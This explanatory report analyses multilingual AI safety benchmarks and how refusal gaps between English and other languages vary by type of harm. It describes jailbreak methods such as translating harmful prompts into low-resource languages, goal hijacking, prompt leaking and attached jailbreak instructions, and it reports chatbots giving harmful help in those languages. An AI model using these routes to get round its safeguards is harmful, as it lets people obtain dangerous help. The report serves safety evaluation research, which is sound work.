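# How refusal gaps between languages vary by type of harm in multilingual AI safety benchmarks

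## What it means for language and hazard to interact

Developers train large language models to refuse requests that could lead to harm, such as help with weapons, fraud or self-harm. Researchers test this training by giving a model harmful requests and counting how often it complies. The standard tests are in English, but since 2023 a growing number of groups have run such tests in other languages, and they usually find that models refuse less reliably in those languages. For example, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of training text, 78.9% in a middle group, and 43.9% in languages with little.

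Averages like these combine many kinds of harm, but some test sets sort their requests by kind. XSafety, which *All Languages Matter* (2023) introduced, has 14 kinds in ten languages, and MultiJail has 18, also in ten. Researchers using such sets often report that the gap between English and another language is wider for some harms than for others. A developer who trusts this result might focus the next round of safety training on weapons in Swahili instead of on Swahili in general. That would make sense only if the pattern comes from how the model handles weapons, and not from how the test was built or graded.

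### From a request to a rate

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, shows the usual construction on a large scale. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, start from a list of 12 hazard categories, the types of harm under which a benchmark files its prompts. Each category has a written rule. A response about violent crime, for instance, may describe the crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. Contractors then supplied 1,000 prompts per category for the official test. Software sends each prompt to the model, collects the response and passes it to a grader, which labels it as violating the rule or not. The grader here is an ensemble of language models, with people checking a small sample; a language model in this role is an LLM judge. The last step is division:

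unsafe rate = unsafe responses ÷ all responses × 100%

The benchmark gives this figure for the whole set and for each category. Other papers call it the attack success rate or jailbreak success rate.

The procedure scores each response under its prompt's category, even when the response contains a different kind of harm. Ghosh and colleagues point out that a defamation prompt can draw a response that defames nobody but helps with a nonviolent crime, and that response still counts toward the defamation score. The unsafe rate and the refusal rate, which is the share of responses that decline the request, need not add up to 100%. A model can also give a harmless answer without declining, or produce an invalid response, meaning one that is incoherent or off the subject. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, warns that counting every non-refusal as harmful help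 would exaggerate the risk.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the rate of harmful answers as an estimate of the probability that a request drawn from some population of harmful requests gets a harmful answer. The rate is therefore not a direct measure of how safe a model is. Two rates are comparable only if the two populations are worth comparing and the prompts and grader measure both of them well. Neither condition can be assumed when the rates come from different languages.

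### Getting the prompts into another language

Languages differ enormously in how much text they offer for training a model. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) sorts 12 languages into high, medium and low resource levels by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. It classes Russian and Vietnamese as high, Korean and Thai as medium, and Malay and Bengali as low. Ghosh and colleagues define a low-resource language more loosely, as one that lacks online datasets, digitized text and language tools. Studies thus define low-resource differently, and a language's share of the web is at best a proxy for how much safety training a model received in it.

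The most common way to test another language is to translate existing prompts, which produces a parallel test set with the same prompts in every language. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024) describes M-ALERT, which used machine translation to put an English set into five languages. For its Command A model, Cohere also had annotators correct the machine translations and make them sound natural. *Command A* (2025) says the languages can be compared directly because they all use the same set of prompts. Translation keeps both the request and its setting the same, so a question about an American agency is still about that agency in Korean, even though few Koreans would have reason to ask it.

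A localized prompt (some papers say transcreated) keeps the harmful purpose of the original but replaces its local details. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of language from the effect of setting by putting each of 670 prompts with local references into four versions: English with American institutions, Korean with American institutions, English with Korean institutions, and Korean with Korean institutions. Comparing the first version with the second isolates the effect of language, and comparing the first with the third isolates the effect of setting. A study with only the first and fourth versions could not separate the two. The design depends on judgements about equivalence, such as which Korean military site corresponds to a given American one, and a model may know more about one site than the other.

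Natively written prompts are composed from scratch, not translated, by people who use the language in daily life. Ghosh and colleagues commissioned the Indian organization Tattle Civic Tech to write 1,000 Hindi prompts on hate and another 1,000 on sex-related crimes, working with social workers, psychologists and journalists, because the main suppliers had relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of Hindi-speaking India. Such prompts are the most likely to resemble what people there would ask. But they share only a category name with an English set, so if the Hindi prompts draw more harmful answers, the language may be responsible, or the Hindi writers may have asked for worse things.

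In practice the methods overlap. *IndicSafe* (2026), a South Asian test set, replaced untranslatable prompts with more local ones, and dropped from a language's set any that still failed review. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), which reports a joint test in ten languages for government institutes, notes that prompts should ideally be rewritten for each culture, but that even then equivalence across languages is hard to achieve. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, found that translation remains the main way of making test sets for low-resource languages.

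### A difference of differences

Take two hazards, A and B, and two languages, English and Bengali. The following unsafe rates are invented.

| | English | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 1% | 5% |
| Hazard B | 10% | 20% |

The language gap is the difference between the two languages for one hazard: 4 percentage points for A and 10 for B. The main effect of language is the average of the two, 7 points. The main effect of hazard is the average difference between B and A: 9 points in English and 15 in Bengali, so 12. If main effects were the whole story, every hazard would show the same language gap. An interaction is the departure from that. Writing p for an unsafe rate,

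interaction = (p[B, Bengali] − p[B, English]) − (p[A, Bengali] − p[A, English]) = 10 − 4 = 6 points

Subtracting the hazard difference in English from the hazard difference in Bengali also gives 6 (15 − 9). The arithmetic does not show whether Bengali is harder for hazard B or hazard B is harder in Bengali.

So hazard B has the wider gap, at least in percentage points. The same four numbers allow other comparisons.

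| Measure of the gap | Hazard A | Hazard B | Wider for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in unsafe rates | 4 points | 10 points | B |
| Ratio of unsafe rates | 5 | 2 | A |
| Difference in log-odds | 1.65 | 0.81 | A |
| Relative fall in the safe share | 4% | 11% | B |

The log-odds of a rate p is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). It rises from −4.60 to −2.94 for hazard A and from −2.20 to −1.39 for hazard B. Most statistical models of yes-or-no outcomes use this scale, and when unsafe rates are low, comparing log-odds gives much the same result as comparing ratios of those rates. The last row of the table uses the ratio of safe responses instead (99% falling to 95%, 90% falling to 80%), which reverses the ranking. Anyone who compares ratios therefore has to say whether they are for safe or unsafe responses. Log-odds don't have this problem, because swapping safe for unsafe only changes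 the sign.

Which row to use depends on the question. Per thousand requests, Bengali adds 40 harmful answers on hazard A and 100 on hazard B, so someone who wants to prevent as many harmful answers as possible should start with B. Someone who wants to know where a protection that works in English has failed to carry over will look at A, where the unsafe rate is five times the English rate. Existing work uses both approaches. *SomaliBench Eval* subtracts refusal rates. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, fit a model in log-odds and look for prompts that are unexpectedly hard in one language, a pattern test theorists call differential item functioning. The two methods could rank the same hazards in opposite orders even when both are applied correctly.

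Statisticians have long known this problem from medicine. *Interpretation of interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) discusses a study in which smoking alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 21.7, asbestos alone by 10.2, and the two together by 43.1. The combined effect was slightly, but not significantly, above the 30.9 expected if the effects added, and far below the 221.3 expected if they multiplied. Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction removable if some change of scale makes it disappear. The interaction in the invented example nearly disappears on the square root of the rate, where the two gaps are 0.124 and 0.131. But they advise against choosing a scale only to remove an interaction if the scale is hard to interpret, as the square root of an unsafe rate is.

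A reversal in the direction of the gap shows up on any scale that keeps higher rates higher. Suppose a third hazard had an unsafe rate of 8% in English and 4% in Bengali. Its Bengali gap would be negative on every such scale, while the gap for A would be positive, so changing the scale could not make them equal. A claim that the direction of the language gap depends on the hazard is therefore stronger than a claim that its size does, provided there are enough prompts to rule out chance.

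That condition is hard to meet because an interaction combines the sampling error of four refusal rates, while a language gap combines that of only two. With 100 prompts per cell, treated as independent samples, the 6-point interaction above has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so chance alone could easily produce it. With 1,000 prompts per cell, the standard error drops to about 1.8 points.

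### When English is close to zero

Well-defended models often give almost no harmful answers in English, and at that floor the hazards become hard to tell apart. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, ran prompts from HarmBench, a standard English test set, on the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in six languages. English produced no unsafe response to 50 plain requests and none to 25 requests that came with supporting context. In Yoruba the rates were 2% and 24%, in Hindi 4% and 20%. (These are styles of prompt and not hazards, but the arithmetic is the same.)

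Context appears to widen the language gap, but the figures are also consistent with context making requests harder to refuse in every language, including English. The English rate is zero in both groups, so the measured gap equals the other language's rate. The 95% intervals for English extend to 7.1% for plain requests and 13.3% for requests with context, so the true English rates could differ considerably. Neither ratios nor log-odds resolve this, because the ratios would divide by zero and the log-odds of zero are infinite.

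The floor can also make the language gap appear to differ between hazards. Suppose Bengali raises the log-odds of a harmful answer by exactly 1 for every hazard, so that there is no interaction on this scale. A hazard with a harmful-answer rate of 10% in English rises to 23%, and one at 0.1% rises to 0.27%. The gaps are 13 and 0.17 percentage points, and a test with 100 prompts per category would probably find no harmful answers for the rarer hazard in either language. Prompts at the extremes carry so little information that Zhang and colleagues discard any with a safe rate below 5% or above 95% when choosing the prompts that anchor their scale. Harder prompts or repeated sampling can raise the English rate above the floor, but they test a somewhat different thing.

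### What else could produce the pattern

Even an interaction that is large, persists after a change of scale and is based on many prompts has at least six possible causes, and several may be at work together. Gaikwad says that his own small experiment cannot determine how much each one contributes.

Uneven safety training could explain why the refusal gap between languages depends on the hazard. Developers may have covered one hazard thoroughly in English and hardly at all in Bengali, while refusals for another hazard transferred from English without training in Bengali. The natural response would be to add Bengali training examples for the first hazard, but these may be the wrong examples if the model already detects the harm. *Low-Resource Safety Failures* reports that the model's internal activity distinguishes harmful from harmless requests even in languages where it seldom refuses. In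 that case, the link between detecting harm and refusing needs repair.

A translation may have changed the request. Native speakers working with Zhang and colleagues found that a MultiJail prompt about car theft had been translated as one about warming up a car. Such errors may be more frequent in some categories than in others, since slang and euphemism are more common in some kinds of crime. The remedy is to correct the test set and run it again, because training the model on the faulty prompt would teach it to refuse harmless questions about warming up a car.

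Graders err too, and an interaction appears if they err more in one cell than in the rest. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula. If a is the true unsafe rate, the rate one should expect to observe is

(share of harmful responses caught) × a + (share of harmless responses wrongly flagged) × (1 − a)

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the observed rates are 60% and 46% because the judge errs in different directions. The same can happen between cells of a language-by-hazard table. Suppose a table has four cells, each with a true rate of 5%, and the judge catches 90% of harmful responses in each. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses in three cells and 8% in the cell for hate speech in Bengali, the observed rates are about 5.5% in the three cells and 12.1% in the fourth. The judge's errors alone produce an interaction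 of nearly 7 percentage points. Correcting for them requires enough human labels in every cell to estimate the judge's errors there.

Sometimes the model cannot do the harmful task in the other language. Gaikwad dropped HarmBench's copyright prompts because the model reproduced English song lyrics on request but could not write fluent Yoruba ones, which made it look safer in Yoruba. This problem affects hazards that call for long or technical answers more than those that a sentence can satisfy. It disappears as models improve, so it makes sense to count invalid responses separately and test each new model afresh. The problem may be small for current commercial models. Zhang and colleagues checked xAI's Grok models, where they most suspected it, and attributed only 2.2% of responses to incomprehension.

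A few unusual prompts can determine the result for a whole category. *SomaliBench Eval* finds English-to-Somali refusal gaps ranging from 53 percentage points for misinformation to 80 for privacy, but each category has only 10 to 20 prompts, so a single prompt moves a rate by 5 to 10 points. The paper recommends treating the category figures as directional. Small categories can also contain prompts that do not belong in them. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from another team's test set. They judged that answering would clearly violate the cited policy for one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless. Using more prompts helps, as does publishing results for each prompt, so that others can check whether a gap for privacy, for example, comes from just three questions.

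Finally, what counts as a hazard may differ between languages. In a mild example from MLCommons' *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026), a user asks whether to give a Chinese colleague a clock as a retirement present. An encouraging answer would be acceptable elsewhere but is a poor one here, because the Chinese phrase for giving a clock sounds like one for attending a funeral. The stakes are higher with insults, defamation or advice on local law. In such cases the test lacks measurement equivalence, which requires it to measure the same thing on the same scale in every group compared. More training toward the English standard could make matters worse, since the model would learn to refuse requests that speakers of the other language consider harmless and to answer ones they consider harmful. People who live with the language have to decide what belongs in the hazard category before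 anyone can measure the gap.

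## The first translated test sets, 2023

In October 2023 three research groups reported that leading chatbots answered harmful requests far more often in some other languages than in English. A team from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Tencent built XSafety, the test set used in *All Languages Matter*. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced MultiJail in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated an existing English test set into 12 languages for *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. All three groups tested the same requests in each language and broke down their results by type of request as well as by language. Those breakdowns are among the earliest figures on whether the language gap depends on the type of harm.

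### Where the prompts came from

Most of XSafety's prompts were originally in Chinese. Its team took 13 categories from a safety test for Chinese models that another group had published earlier in 2023, removed prompts tied to China, and kept 200 per category. The team sampled another 200 items for a fourteenth category from SafeText, an English test of common sense about physical danger. They used Google Translate to translate the 2,800 prompts into the rest of the ten languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, French, German, Russian, Japanese, Arabic, Hindi and Bengali), and professional translators proofread the output. The proofreading cost $3,000, or about 12 cents per translated prompt. To check consistency, the team compared how varied the words and short phrases were in each language. Most languages scored alike, with Japanese and Bengali somewhat lower. Because this check compared whole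 collections, it could not identify individual prompts whose meaning had changed.

In XSafety, the English prompts in 13 of the 14 categories are translations from Chinese. Most studies instead translate English prompts into other languages, so poor translation could account for part of the gap between English and the other languages. ChatGPT's unsafe rate on XSafety was 8.1% for the Chinese prompts, nearly all of them originals, and 1.0% for the English ones. Poor translation into Chinese can hardly explain that difference, although the English prompts may have lost some of their force in translation.

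MultiJail has 315 prompts, all originally in English. Fifteen come from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, and the other 300 come from Anthropic's collection of recorded attempts to get harmful answers from a model. Deng and colleagues sampled from the more harmful conversations in that collection and kept only the first sentence of each. An opening sentence can be milder than the conversation that follows, and when Zhang and colleagues later had a language model rate the English prompts, it rated 45 of the 315 as benign or mostly harmless. Anthropic's collection already had tags for type of harm, and Deng and colleagues tagged the other 15 prompts the same way, making 18 tags in all.

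Native speakers translated MultiJail into three high-resource languages (Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese), three medium-resource languages (Arabic, Korean and Thai) and three low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). Other native speakers checked a sample of the translations, with a target pass rate above 97%, but some errors remained, including the one in the car-theft prompt described earlier.

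Yong and colleagues translated AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions in English, with Google Translate, which charged two cents per thousand characters. They left the translations uncorrected because they wanted to know what an attacker with no language skills could do. They grouped the languages by a published classification of how much data each one has. The low-resource group is Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. Bengali, which MultiJail treats as low-resource, is in the middle group with Ukrainian, Thai and Hebrew. The high-resource group is Chinese, Arabic, Italian and Hindi.

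To test whether cheaper machine translation distorts the results, Deng and colleagues replaced their human translations with machine ones. ChatGPT's average unsafe rate over the nine languages was 11.15% with machine translation and 10.19% with human translation, a difference of about 27 responses out of 2,835. Machine translation therefore did nearly as well for estimating an average language gap. However, Deng and colleagues did not report the comparison by tag, and an average can stay the same while the rate rises for one hazard and falls for another.

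### The overall gap

XSafety and MultiJail both tested the June 2023 version of ChatGPT. MultiJail also tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4, as did the AdvBench study. In the main experiments, each model answered each prompt once, at settings that minimize random variation.

The graders differed more. The XSafety team translated the responses for 13 of its categories into English and had ChatGPT label each one safe or unsafe. ChatGPT's labels matched human ones about nine times in ten. Deng and colleagues also translated responses into English, but had GPT-4 label them safe, unsafe or invalid. In the AdvBench study, people labelled English translations of the responses. They counted a response as harmful if it stayed on the subject and either encouraged the harm or offered at least one usable step toward it. A response stating that the model did not understand the language counted as a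 refusal, and nonsense or a misreading of the request counted as unclear.

The three studies have only four languages in common. The table gives the unsafe rate in each.

| | XSafety, ChatGPT | MultiJail, ChatGPT | MultiJail, GPT-4 | AdvBench, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.95% | 0.96% |
| Chinese | 8.1% | 2.2% | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| Arabic | 9.2% | 6.0% | 3.5% | 3.7% |
| Bengali | 37.4% | 28.3% | 12.7% | 13.3% |

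English is lowest and Bengali highest in every column. The two GPT-4 columns are nearly the same, even though the prompts, translators and graders were all different, which is good evidence for a main effect of language in these models. The amount of text available in a language doesn't fully explain this effect. On XSafety, ChatGPT did worse in French (13.7%) than in Arabic, even though French had about sixty times Arabic's share of the training text of GPT-3, the nearest model with published figures.

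The unsafe rates in the English row are all close to zero. MultiJail's English rates correspond to two unsafe responses for ChatGPT and three for GPT-4. AdvBench's corresponds to five, and XSafety's to about 28, or an average of two per category. The language gap for a hazard is therefore nearly equal to its unsafe rate in the other language, and a wide gap does not necessarily mean that protection failed to carry over from English.

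Results for weaker models show how much the grading matters. In XSafety, the open model Vicuna had an unsafe rate of 6.0% in English and 81.6% in Bengali. In MultiJail, a version of Vicuna gave unsafe answers to only 23.5% of the Bengali prompts, but invalid answers to 74.6%. The prompts differ, and perhaps the model versions too, but XSafety's yes-or-no grading has no separate category for gibberish, which may well account for some of the 81.6%. In MultiJail, Vicuna also had a higher unsafe rate in English (57.1%) than in other languages (37.3% on average), the reverse of the usual gap, but nearly a third of its responses outside English were invalid.

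These gaps were found in models from 2023. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scores safety from 0 to 1 on a test set in four languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 both in English and on the full set. The other 12 models scored an average of 0.03 lower on the full set than in English. Since English makes up a quarter of that set, their average gap between English and the other three languages was about 0.04.

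### Hazards and forms of attack in XSafety

XSafety's 14 categories are of several kinds. Seven name a type of harm:

- insult
- unfairness
- crimes and illegal activities
- physical harm
- mental health
- privacy and property
- ethics and morality

Six name a way of putting a request:

- goal hijacking, which tells the model to drop the question it was asked and print a given sentence
- prompt leaking, which asks the model to reveal its own instructions
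- role play, which assigns the model a character
- unsafe instruction topic, which sets a task on an inappropriate subject
- inquiry with unsafe opinion, which builds a harmful assumption into a question
- reverse exposure, which asks for a list of things to avoid in order to get at the things themselves

The last category, commonsense physical safety, is a multiple-choice test. That leaves only half of the prompts in each language, 1,400 of 2,800, in categories named after a hazard in the ordinary sense.

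ChatGPT's two weakest categories are both in the other half. *All Languages Matter* charts results by category only for ChatGPT, and reports that commonsense physical safety was the hardest, with a large gap between English and the other languages. Each item in this category describes an everyday aim and some ways of achieving it, then asks which one is dangerous, so the model has nothing to refuse. A wrong choice counts as unsafe, which means that a model that cannot read Bengali and guesses would score 50% unsafe on two-option items. *All Languages Matter* attributes the gap to missing knowledge in languages with little training text. A model with no safety training would probably show the same pattern.

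Goal hijacking came second, with an English rate well below that of every other language. The harm in such a prompt depends on the sentence the model is told to print. One example praises junk food and another recommends violence, so the category mixes health misinformation with incitement. ChatGPT declined the violent example in English, but in Chinese it printed the sentence and then argued against it for a paragraph. Closing this gap would require teaching the model when to ignore an instruction in Chinese, which is different from teaching it about violence.

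Among the seven hazards, the paper singles out ethics and morality as having relatively high unsafe rates outside English. It gives no figures for single categories, but it does give rates for two groups of categories in an experiment on safety instructions: three hazards (ethics and morality, insult, and crime) and three forms of attack (goal hijacking, prompt leaking and unsafe topics). With no safety instruction, ChatGPT's unsafe rates were as follows.

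| | Chinese | Russian | Japanese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hazards | 15.2% | 13.0% | 23.7% | 19.5% |
| Three forms of attack | 12.8% | 21.3% | 18.2% | 29.3% |

In Hindi the attacks did 9.8 points better than the hazards, and in Japanese they did 5.5 points worse, so the interaction is 15.3 points. With 600 prompts per cell, its standard error is about 3.4 points if the prompts are independent, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The difference also changes direction, so no change of scale could remove the interaction. This is the clearest interaction in the three studies, but it is between language and the kind of category, and the table has no English column.

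The team also tried adding an instruction to answer safely under the named category. This lowered the average unsafe rate over the four languages from 18% to 6% for the hazards, but only from 20% to 13% for the attacks. For the hazards, the model apparently already had much of what it needed to answer safely in all four languages, and a reminder was enough to make it use that.

### Weapons in Bengali, substance abuse in Thai

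MultiJail separates the form of attack from the type of harm. Deng and colleagues sent every prompt first as a plain request and then with a widely shared English jailbreak instruction attached. The instruction raised ChatGPT's unsafe rate from 0.63% to 72.06% in English, and from 10.19% to 80.92% on average in the other languages. The language gap changed little in percentage points, from 9.6 to 8.9, but fell from 16 to 1.1 as a ratio. For GPT-4, the gap grew from 5.0 to 12.5 points. Whether the attack narrowed or widened the language gap therefore depends on the model and on whether the gap is measured in points or as a ratio.

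Deng and colleagues chart how often ChatGPT answered the plain requests unsafely, for each tag in each language. They point out that requests about weapons drew unsafe answers notably more often in Bengali than in the other languages, and that requests about substance abuse did so in Thai. They call the Thai difference significant but report no statistical test. They take both results as signs of language-specific vulnerabilities.

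The weapons result is weaker evidence of an interaction between language and hazard than it looks. ChatGPT's unsafe rate over all tags was 28.3% in Bengali, the highest of any language and nearly three times the average for non-English languages. Bengali would probably have the highest rate for most tags, including weapons, even if language and hazard did not interact.

Thai's overall unsafe rate (18.1%) was lower than Bengali's, but its rate for substance abuse was higher. This reversal would be good evidence that the gap between languages depends on the type of harm if it were based on enough prompts. An even split of the 315 prompts over 18 tags would give each tag only 17 or 18, so a few drug questions that ChatGPT happened to answer in Thai, or that the translators happened to soften in Bengali, could reverse the order.

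Prompts can also carry more than one tag, which puts more prompts in each cell but means that the cells are not independent evidence. Among the prompts Zhang and colleagues list, one about a biological agent counts toward both violence and weapons, and one about selling drugs to children counts toward both child abuse and substance abuse. If ChatGPT answers the second in Thai, the rates for both tags rise, and the chart cannot show which subject was responsible.

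Deng and colleagues also tried a remedy that did not target particular hazards. Starting from a small number of seed examples, they had ChatGPT generate 50 English training examples (15 harmful requests with safe replies, the rest ordinary tasks) and translate them into the nine other languages, then fine-tuned the model on all of them. The average unsafe rate outside English fell from 10.19% to 3.95%. In a separate comparison, raising the share of safety examples from zero to 30% lowered accuracy on two general language tests from 46.7% to 41.4%. The result is still relevant to a developer choosing between training on weapons in Swahili and training on Swahili in general, because a small amount of general training in these languages removed more than half of the unsafe answers. The results are not broken down by tag, so they don't show whether the remaining unsafe answers were concentrated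 in particular hazards.

### Sixteen topics and a combined score

Yong and colleagues sorted the 520 AdvBench prompts into 16 topics and compared GPT-4's unsafe rates on each across the three groups of languages. The low-resource group had the highest rate on 15 of them. The exception was child sexual abuse material, where the middle group had an equally high rate because GPT-4 answered many of these prompts in Thai. Within the low-resource group, the rates were highest for terrorism (including bomb-making), financial manipulation (such as insider trading and counterfeit money) and misinformation (such as conspiracy theories and misleading reviews).

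Yong and colleagues count an attack on a prompt as successful if GPT-4 gives harmful help in at least one of the four languages in a group, so these rates do not describe any single language. The measure is right for the attacker they had in mind, who tries one language after another until something works. But it is misleading as a comparison between languages, because each group gets four attempts at every prompt and English gets only one.

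| | Average of the four languages | At least one of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Low-resource | 35.2% | 79.0% |
| Middle | 8.3% | 21.9% |
| High-resource | 3.4% | 11.0% |

The often-quoted comparison for GPT-4 is between a combined score of 79% and less than 1% for English. A like-for-like comparison would set English against Zulu, the worst single language, at 53.1%, or against the low-resource average of 35.2%. The gap is large either way, but the combined score is more than double the low-resource average.

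The combined score can make two topics seem further apart or closer together than they are in any one language. Suppose failures in the four languages are independent. A topic with an unsafe rate of 5% in each language then gets a combined score of 18.5%, and one with 10% gets 34.4%, so a difference of 5 points grows to about 16. At higher rates the difference shrinks. Topics with unsafe rates of 50% and 60% get combined scores of 93.8% and 97.4%, so a difference of 10 points falls to less than 4.

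The combined score also depends on whether GPT-4 fails on the same prompts in each language. If a topic has ten prompts and GPT-4 answers two in each of four languages, the combined score is 20% when they are always the same two and 80% when they never overlap. The rate in each language is 20% either way. Terrorism could therefore rank above another topic because GPT-4 answered more of its prompts in each language, or because the prompts it answered differed more from one language to the next.

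A combined score also can't be lower than that of the worst language in the group, so Thai alone could bring the middle group level on child sexual abuse material. The finding concerns one language and one hazard, and gives no reason to expect the same in Hebrew or Ukrainian. If it holds, it would be a stronger sign of an interaction than the ranking of the top three topics, since GPT-4's overall rate in Thai was only 10.4%. The paper does not give the topic's rate for each language, which is needed to check the finding.

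Unclear responses made up 66.5% of GPT-4's responses in Hmong and 65.8% in Guarani, compared with 29.8% in Zulu and none in English. In many of them, GPT-4 only identified the language or translated the request. In others, it misread the request, sometimes taking "script" in requests for a hacking script to mean the script of a play. This mistake lowers the rate of unsafe responses for hacking but not for fraud or terrorism, so the language gap would look narrower for hacking even if GPT-4 were equally willing to help with all three.

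### Prompts per cell

None of the three studies gives confidence intervals for its results by hazard, but we can roughly estimate the margins of error from the number of prompts. The table below assumes independent prompts and a true unsafe rate of 20% in the non-English language. Its last column gives the margin of error for the difference between two hazards in that language. With English unsafe rates near zero for both hazards, roughly the same margin applies to the difference between their language gaps, in percentage points.

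| Test set | Prompts per category | 95% margin for one rate | 95% margin for a difference between two hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSafety | 200 | ±6 points | ±8 points |
| AdvBench topics | about 33 on average | ±14 points | ±19 points |
| MultiJail tags | about 18, more with multiple tags | ±18 points | ±26 points |

XSafety was large enough to detect a 10-point difference between two hazards, while MultiJail could detect only differences of roughly 25 points or more. The margins for AdvBench would be even wider if several prompts in a topic make nearly the same request, because near-copies are not independent evidence.

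Deng and colleagues repeated one experiment three times with random variation switched on. ChatGPT's unsafe rate in Thai averaged 21.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. This standard deviation measures how much the answers change when the prompts stay the same. Drawing a different set of prompts would add a standard error of about 2.3 points for all 315 Thai prompts, and nearly 10 points for a tag with 18 prompts.

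Looking for the most striking cells makes chance findings more likely. MultiJail's chart has 162 cells outside English, and about eight of them would be expected to stand out at the usual 5% level even if language and hazard did not interact. The results for weapons in Bengali and substance abuse in Thai may be real, but Deng and colleagues chose to mention those two after seeing the whole chart. A proper test would be to fit a model with main effects for language and hazard and check whether adding an interaction improves the fit by more than chance would. None of the three groups reported such a test.

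The studies also can't be combined to make up for their small samples, because their categories hardly overlap. XSafety has no category for weapons or terrorism, and any prompts about fraud or drugs fall under crime. MultiJail has no equivalent of XSafety's goal hijacking category. Terrorism in AdvBench includes bomb-making, which could fall under weapons, violence or terrorism in MultiJail. Each study's breakdown by hazard also covers only one model, ChatGPT in two studies and GPT-4 in the third. When Zhang and colleagues ran MultiJail on newer commercial models in 2026, even the overall effect of language had become less uniform, with 22 of 61 model configurations least safe in English.

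## Later translated test sets and whether they agree

M-ALERT, the machine-translated set described in *LLMs Lost in Translation*, is much larger than the 2023 test sets. It has about 15,000 prompts in each of five languages (English, French, German, Italian and Spanish), sorted into 32 narrow categories. The team ran 39 models on it and examined ten in detail, most of them from 2024.

Three systems translated each prompt, and a quality estimator picked the best translation. Human reviewers gave a sample of the translations an average score of 0.95 out of 1. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, then labelled each response safe or unsafe. The team chose these languages partly because good translation systems exist for them. Poor translation is therefore less likely to explain the results, but M-ALERT provides no evidence on low-resource languages.

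### High rates and wide gaps in M-ALERT

*LLMs Lost in Translation* reports that two categories drew unsafe responses across models and languages, cannabis and propaganda (which includes requests for fake news articles). In its tables, this largely holds for propaganda. Nine of the ten models fell short of the paper's threshold of 99% safe responses in every one of the five languages, and five of those nine were below 90% in every language. The tenth, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, passed the threshold in Spanish and Italian. The results for cannabis are less uniform, since Google's Gemma 2 responded safely to every English prompt about it.

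The table averages the unsafe rates of the ten models for six of the categories. The gap is Italian minus English, calculated before rounding.

| Category | English | Italian | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 38.5% | 23.3% | −15.2 |
| Cannabis | 17.5% | 20.8% | 3.4 |
| Kidnapping | 10.7% | 15.1% | 4.4 |
| Privacy | 7.1% | 8.3% | 1.2 |
| Cybercrime | 5.8% | 7.3% | 1.5 |
| Tax crime | 3.9% | 10.7% | 6.8 |

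Propaganda has the highest unsafe rate of the six hazards in both languages, but it ranks last by language gap because it is the only one with a higher rate in English than in Italian. Tax crime has the lowest English rate and the widest gap.

The direction of the propaganda gap also varies by model. English was the least safe language for four of the ten models, including Llama-3.1-8B, which gave safe responses to 55.1% of the English prompts and 96.5% of the German ones. German was the least safe for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0.

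The paper illustrates the Llama-3.1 result with a request for a fabricated news story about a politician. The model refused in German but wrote a joke story about hamburgers in English. The team checked the example and found the translation and the label accurate, but many readers would call the English response satire. Propaganda had not stood out in ALERT, the English set that M-ALERT translates, because the classifier used there had no dedicated rule for it. The grader's rules therefore partly determine which hazard looks worst.

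### Tax crime in Italian

The paper's main example of an inconsistency between languages is tax crime. Llama-3-8B responded safely to all the English prompts on this subject but to only 67.7% of the Italian ones. (The model is Llama 3.2 in the abstract but Llama-3-8B in the tables and the worked example.) It was 98.8% safe in French, 97.3% in Spanish and 93.0% in German, so the problem was mostly confined to Italian. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/328, which implies 328 prompts. If the prompts are independent, the standard error of the Italian figure is about 2.6 points, which is too small for chance to explain the 32-point gap with English.

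The same tables show an even wider gap for Aya-23-8B, an open model from Cohere, which was 88.5% safe in English and 42.6% safe in French on a self-harm category about thinness. On suicide, its English and French rates were within 3 percentage points of each other.

Neither gap appeared in the same company's next model. Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released three months after Llama-3-8B, was 99.7% safe on tax crime in Italian. Cohere's later and larger Aya Expanse was 98.3% safe on thinness in French. A large, statistically well-supported interaction in one model can therefore give little reason to expect the same interaction in another, even from the same developer.

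### Refusal gaps in Somali

SomaliBench is much smaller, but it covers a language that the tested models handle badly. It has 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench and AdvBench, paired with Somali translations that the study's author, a native speaker, verified. *SomaliBench Eval* compares four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Refusal rates were lower in Somali than in English by 93 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 78 for Aya-23-8B, 71 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 40 for Gemma-2-9B.

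Averaged over the models, the gaps by hazard category were:

- privacy: 80 points
- harmful instruction (physical harm, fraud and other illegal activity): 76 points
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: 73 points
- self-harm: 73 points
- cybersecurity: 70 points
- hate speech: 70 points
- misinformation: 53 points

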